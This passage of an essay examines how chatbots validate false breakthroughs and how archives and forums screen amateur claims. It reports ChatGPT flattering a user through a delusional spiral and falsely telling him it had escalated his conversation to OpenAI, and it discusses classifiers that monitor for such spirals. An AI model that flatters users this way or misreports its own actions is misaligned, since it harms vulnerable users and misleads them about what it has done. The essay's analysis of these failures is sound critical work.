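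Steven Adler led safety-related research projects and products at OpenAI until late 2024. In October 2025 he published an analysis of the full Brooks transcript in his newsletter, Clear-Eyed AI. He wanted to know, among other things, whether OpenAI could have spotted the problem with tools it already had.

That March, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released classifiers that use a language model to label messages for signs of unhealthy chatbot use. Adler ran some of them on a sample of 200 messages. They labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement with the user, and more than 90% as affirming that the user was unique. How well the classifiers would distinguish Brooks from other users depends on how often they give ordinary conversations the same labels, which these figures don't show. OpenAI had both the classifiers and the conversations, so it could have measured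 this.

After Brooks realised that chronoarithmics was fake, he asked ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI. ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", and later told him it had. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not file such a report. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing the harm and enclosing excerpts. According to Winsome Marketing's blog summary of Adler's findings, he got generic replies about personalisation settings.

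The false report may be the easiest of these failures to fix. OpenAI could give ChatGPT a real reporting function, or train it to say it has none and direct the user to a form. Adler asked companies to make sure their chatbots describe their abilities truthfully, and to staff and train support teams to handle such messages.

He also proposed that companies use the classifiers they have already built and encourage users to start new chats more often. A new chat removes the accumulated praise from the context, though it would help less if the chatbot's memory carried the theory over.

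He also proposes searching conversations by concept instead of by keyword. A keyword search for "chronoarithmics" would find only Brooks, because ChatGPT made the word up. A search for conversations in which a chatbot tells an amateur that they have overturned a science could find people with different theories.

### OpenAI's changes and reported results

In August 2025 OpenAI began suggesting breaks to people in long ChatGPT sessions. Moore and colleagues list other changes from that month, including more empathic replies, referrals to services such as crisis lines, and human review when a user indicates a risk of physical harm. Brooks did not threaten anyone, so his conversation would probably not have reached a reviewer. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in longer conversations.

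In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. On a set of deliberately difficult mental-health conversations, 92% of the updated model's answers passed OpenAI's automated grading, compared with 27% for the previous version. The company also reported that the model was over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

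If this last figure meant that each reply had an independent 5% chance of being bad, someone who asked for 50 reality checks, as Brooks did, would have a 92% chance of getting at least one bad answer. They would also get about 47 good ones, but Brooks got none from ChatGPT.

OpenAI chose the standards, built the grader and published the results, so these figures need outside confirmation. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". The figures also cover only users in distress, which leaves out calm people with false theories.

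Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities, and publish the results of safety experiments regardless of the outcome. They want the records to include borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Such cases would be especially useful for studying discovery claims, because researchers could compare people who spiralled with people who had similar ideas and dropped them.

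Anonymising such records would be difficult, though. If a company removed Brooks's name from his transcript, readers could still identify him by searching for the name of his theory. Researchers might have to study the records on the company's own systems, or work with summaries that leave the theory out.

### Lawsuits and the attorneys general

Brooks's suit is one of seven that the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed against OpenAI in November 2025. Moore and colleagues summarise the allegations as dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. At least one other plaintiff claimed a discovery. Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man, came to believe that he had solved faster-than-light travel, and he needed hospital treatment for mania.

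The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers, demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for independent audits, and for outside researchers to be free to test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. They also wanted companies to treat these outputs somewhat like data breaches, with published response times and direct notice to affected users. The letter created no new legal duty, but the attorneys general can enforce consumer-protection law in their states.

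Notifying users directly could work well for false discoveries. An article about Brooks was enough to end James's belief that ChatGPT was alive, and a company could send every affected user a similar explanation. It would have to word the notice carefully, because someone who already suspects surveillance could take a message about a review of their conversations as proof.

Legal pressure also has a drawback, because a company that worried only about lawsuits would make its chatbot too dismissive. People who lose jobs or relatives after a chatbot endorses a delusion may sue, but someone whose correct proof a chatbot rejects will probably never learn of the mistake and would have trouble proving damages.

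### The cost of watching for spirals

To detect a delusional spiral, a company has to analyse private conversations, often several weeks of them. People tell chatbots about their health and their marriages, and those with a real discovery may not want a stranger at an AI company to read it before they publish.

False alarms make the loss of privacy much larger. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were in a spiral about a discovery, a classifier that flagged 90% of them and 1% of everyone else would flag 72,000 people who were in a spiral and about eight million who weren't. (The rates are invented; the user count is OpenAI's from 2025.) Fewer than one in 100 of the flags would be right. At five minutes per flag, employees would need more than 300 working years to review one week's flags.

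In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, two of the researchers read all 133 messages that their language model had marked as expressing violent thoughts, and confirmed only 82. The researchers recommend using their tool for broad statistics, or as a first filter before people review the messages.

*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a system in which a second language model reads the whole dialogue at every turn and judges, several times over, whether the user and the chatbot are forming an unhealthy attachment. The system did well on 30 invented dialogues, but that is far too few to measure its rate of false alarms, the error that matters here. Even if it raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary conversations, the true rate could still be nearly one in ten.

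A company can still use an unreliable flag if acting on a false alarm does little harm. For example, a second model without access to the earlier praise could write the next assessment of the theory. Eight million people would get a slightly more careful answer, and no employee would have to read their chats. Human review makes sense only when the evidence is much stronger, such as several nights without sleep combined with plans to confront somebody. Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could then join the chat directly, because many of their participants went through repeated crises and a phone number may not be enough for everyone.

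A system that flagged strange theories would also flag some sound ones, and could have flagged Wegener's. Adler's classifiers mostly rated ChatGPT's behaviour, which is a better target. Price's conversation about Problem 1196 consisted of one request and a long proof, so a flattery detector would have found little in it. If a company flags a conversation, it should correct the chatbot's flattery and leave the user free to keep working on the theory.

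### ArXiv's limit of two papers a month

ArXiv receives the claims that people write up as papers. It had 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who far exceeded it.

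On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions per calendar month. The archive calls this a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). As a result, other people's papers can wait days or weeks.

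The limit applies to all subjects combined and includes rejected papers, as theHigherGeometer (2026) points out on the social network Mathstodon. But a paper counts only against the person who submits it, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the rule by taking turns to submit.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose despite the limit, to a record 42,152 in October, about 4% more than in September. The limit may still have had some effect, because in 2024, when there was no such limit, submissions rose roughly 17% from September to October, to about 24,000. But one month is too little to judge by, and the total can keep growing under any individual limit if more people submit.

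Avasthi (2026) objects that, with a limit of two papers a month per submitter, volunteers' time determines how much science enters the record. A single submitter would need 30 years to post the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. But moderators' time was always limited, and without a cap the most prolific authors take the largest share of it. The stronger objection is that the limit ignores quality. Someone who submits two excellent papers has to wait as long to submit another as someone who submits two weak ones.

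The limit hardly matters to an amateur with one result. Endorsement rules matter more. Gault reports that since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. Amateurs without such an address already needed an endorsement, so the change mostly affects newcomers at universities. It may also mean more people are now asking the same endorsers for help.

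In May, arXiv added a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), the ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations of papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. These signs are a good reason to distrust a paper because they show that its author didn't read it properly, but they don't show that its main result is wrong. Someone could be banned for a year over a correct proof with one invented reference, and the rule wouldn't catch a meaningless theory with real references.

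arXiv gives authors no feedback when it declines a paper or decides an appeal. This saves its volunteer moderators a great deal of work, but leaves authors to guess, or ask a chatbot, what went wrong.

### LessWrong's public rejections

LessWrong, the forum where eggsyntax published the advice for people with AI-assisted breakthroughs, checks every new user's first post or comment before it appears. Since 2023 it has also published what it rejects. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that moderators previously had to either let poor posts through for readers to vote down, which wasted many people's time, or block them privately, which meant that nobody could catch the moderators' mistakes. With a public log, they can block a post and still let anyone look for good work among the rejects.

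Rejected writers usually get a reason. Standard reasons include ignoring earlier discussion of the subject, drawing conclusions that don't follow from the premises, and failing to make the point clear in the opening. Writers can contest a decision by messaging the team or raising it publicly. The moderators advise newcomers to start with something short, so that they don't write thousands of words before learning of a basic problem.

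A public log helps only if people read it. One commenter who followed the link wrote "now my eyes hurt", but also reported more respect for the moderators. If few others look, a good post could go unnoticed, much as the 4chan proof did. The log also makes failure public, which could embarrass someone who posted during a manic episode and has since recovered.

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from including any AI-generated text. It originally let established users include it if they added significant value, vouched for everything and left out anything they had not verified or did not understand. It suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced tighter rules in 2026. AI text must now go in labelled blocks, and LessWrong screens established users' posts much as it screens newcomers'.

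Price could not have posted ChatGPT's proof there as a newcomer. He could have written two sentences of his own, saying which problem he thought the model had solved and asking who could check it, and that would probably have been a better first message than the proof. The rule is harder on people who need help with the writing itself. One user, who relied heavily on Claude to turn their thoughts into ordinary prose, compared two of their comments in the same discussion and found that the comment written with Claude had 13 upvotes, while the comment they wrote alone had one. A critic of the 2026 rules argued that doing good research and persuading people to read it are different skills.

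Enforcement also depends on recognising AI text, and one commenter who followed new submissions said this had become much harder within a month or two. A moderator who suspects AI writing can reject a post without finding fault in the argument, so the writer learns why it was rejected but not whether the idea was any good.

### The Erdős problems site and Hossenfelder's consultations

On Bloom's website for the Erdős problems, anyone who knows the subject can reply publicly to a claimed solution. This is how Barreto learned of his mistake over Problem 333 so quickly, and how several people could share the work of checking Price's proof. A public correction also saves others from checking the same claim.

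The arrangement works best when a mistake is easy to point out, and works badly for the very long, unread AI papers that Bloom described. A volunteer who finds an error on page 90 has spent far more time than the sender, who can ask a chatbot for a corrected version and post it the same evening. A formal proof helps because the poster can check it against the volunteers' Lean version of the problem. The site also accepts only claims about problems on its own list, so Brooks could not have posted chronoarithmics there, and an amateur could not post an excellent new question.

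The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder tried a different approach with people who had their own theories of physics. She offered to talk to anyone by Skype for $50 per 20 minutes, and demand was high enough that she brought in other physicists to help. She describes the service in a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, *What I learned as a hired consultant to autodidact physicists*.

Many of her clients were retired or close to it, often with a background in engineering, and had spent years trying to express an idea mathematically. They knew physics mainly from popular accounts and tended to take metaphors and illustrations literally. For example, someone who reads that particles "pop" in and out of existence may build a theory on the popping without knowing the equations the word stands for. She could explain what the existing theory claimed and what a client would need to learn before other physicists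 could understand the idea.

None of them had a breakthrough, but she stopped thinking of them as crackpots. Most wanted to understand nature, as her colleagues did, but lacked their education. Such a conversation can help someone even when their theory is wrong, whereas a rejection from arXiv rarely does. It also gives them a person to ask instead of a chatbot.

Hossenfelder's evidence comes from people who were willing to pay a critic, and they may be unusually open to criticism. The fee also excludes people who can't afford it. A consultant who charges by the minute earns more when clients return, so flattery could be profitable here too. Hossenfelder had a scientific reputation to lose, but a business selling "expert validation" might have no such reputation to protect.

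### Comparing the designs

| | Who pays for the first check | Does a rejected person learn why? | A correct outsider's way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Volunteer moderators | No feedback from moderators | Find an endorser, or a co-author who can submit |
| LessWrong | The forum's own team | Usually, and in public | Write a short post without AI text |
| Erdős problems site | Volunteers who choose to reply | Yes, if anyone replies | Post under the relevant problem |
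| Hossenfelder's consultations | The person with the theory | Yes, in conversation | Pay, then still find somewhere to publish |

Volunteers do the first check in two of these four designs, even though AI companies sell the tools that create much of the extra work. A company could pay for some of the checking, but it should not choose the reviewers or decide which verdicts the reviewers publish, because it would benefit from announcing that its customers had made discoveries.

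### Entry requirements and whom they exclude

Archives and forums could also require more from people, such as a formal proof, before anyone reads their work. This would remove nearly all wrong claims about problems that already have a trusted Lean statement, with little work from volunteers. Applied more widely, the requirement would exclude all of physics, and also much of mathematics, since Lean's library still lacks some of what researchers rely on. It would also have excluded David Smith, who had no proof when he wrote to Craig Kaplan about the hat.

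Another option is to require a one-page claim that gives the result and a test that could show it to be wrong. Brooks would have had to produce something like the solution to a published encryption challenge, and his programs would have failed to find it. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would have fitted easily on one page. A chatbot can write such a page in seconds, so the requirement would not reduce the number of claims, but it would make each one quicker to assess. At three minutes each, 100 claims would take five hours.

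This requirement would not suit some true claims well. Careful reading may be the only way to test a long proof, so mathematicians would have to accept a precise statement and a short account of the new step instead. Price might have struggled to provide even that, because he had an unfamiliar argument and little idea why it worked. Forums would also need to allow questions like Hanny van Arkel's, which contained no claim.

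A refundable deposit would extend Hossenfelder's model by charging only people whose claims failed. However, it would mainly discourage people who doubt their claims, whether or not those claims are wrong. Brooks was certain enough to warn the police, so he would probably have paid. Price thought only that his proof looked right, so he might have decided not to pay and left it in his chat history.

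A commenter on LessWrong's AI policy suggested giving newcomers a standard prompt for getting criticism from a model before they post. Newcomers would do the first check themselves and see the reasons for any criticism, and moderators would not have to trust the model's verdict. A forum should use such a prompt to help people improve their posts, and a person should decide which posts to accept.

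Whatever rules they choose, archives and forums could measure how often they reject good work. Suppose a forum gave specialists 200 rejected submissions, picked at random and mixed with accepted ones so that the specialists couldn't tell which were which. If they found nothing worthwhile among the rejects, the forum could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of its rejections were mistakes. Outsiders can draw the sample themselves if a forum keeps a public log of rejections, as LessWrong does. ArXiv would have to draw its own sample, because outsiders can't see what it declined.
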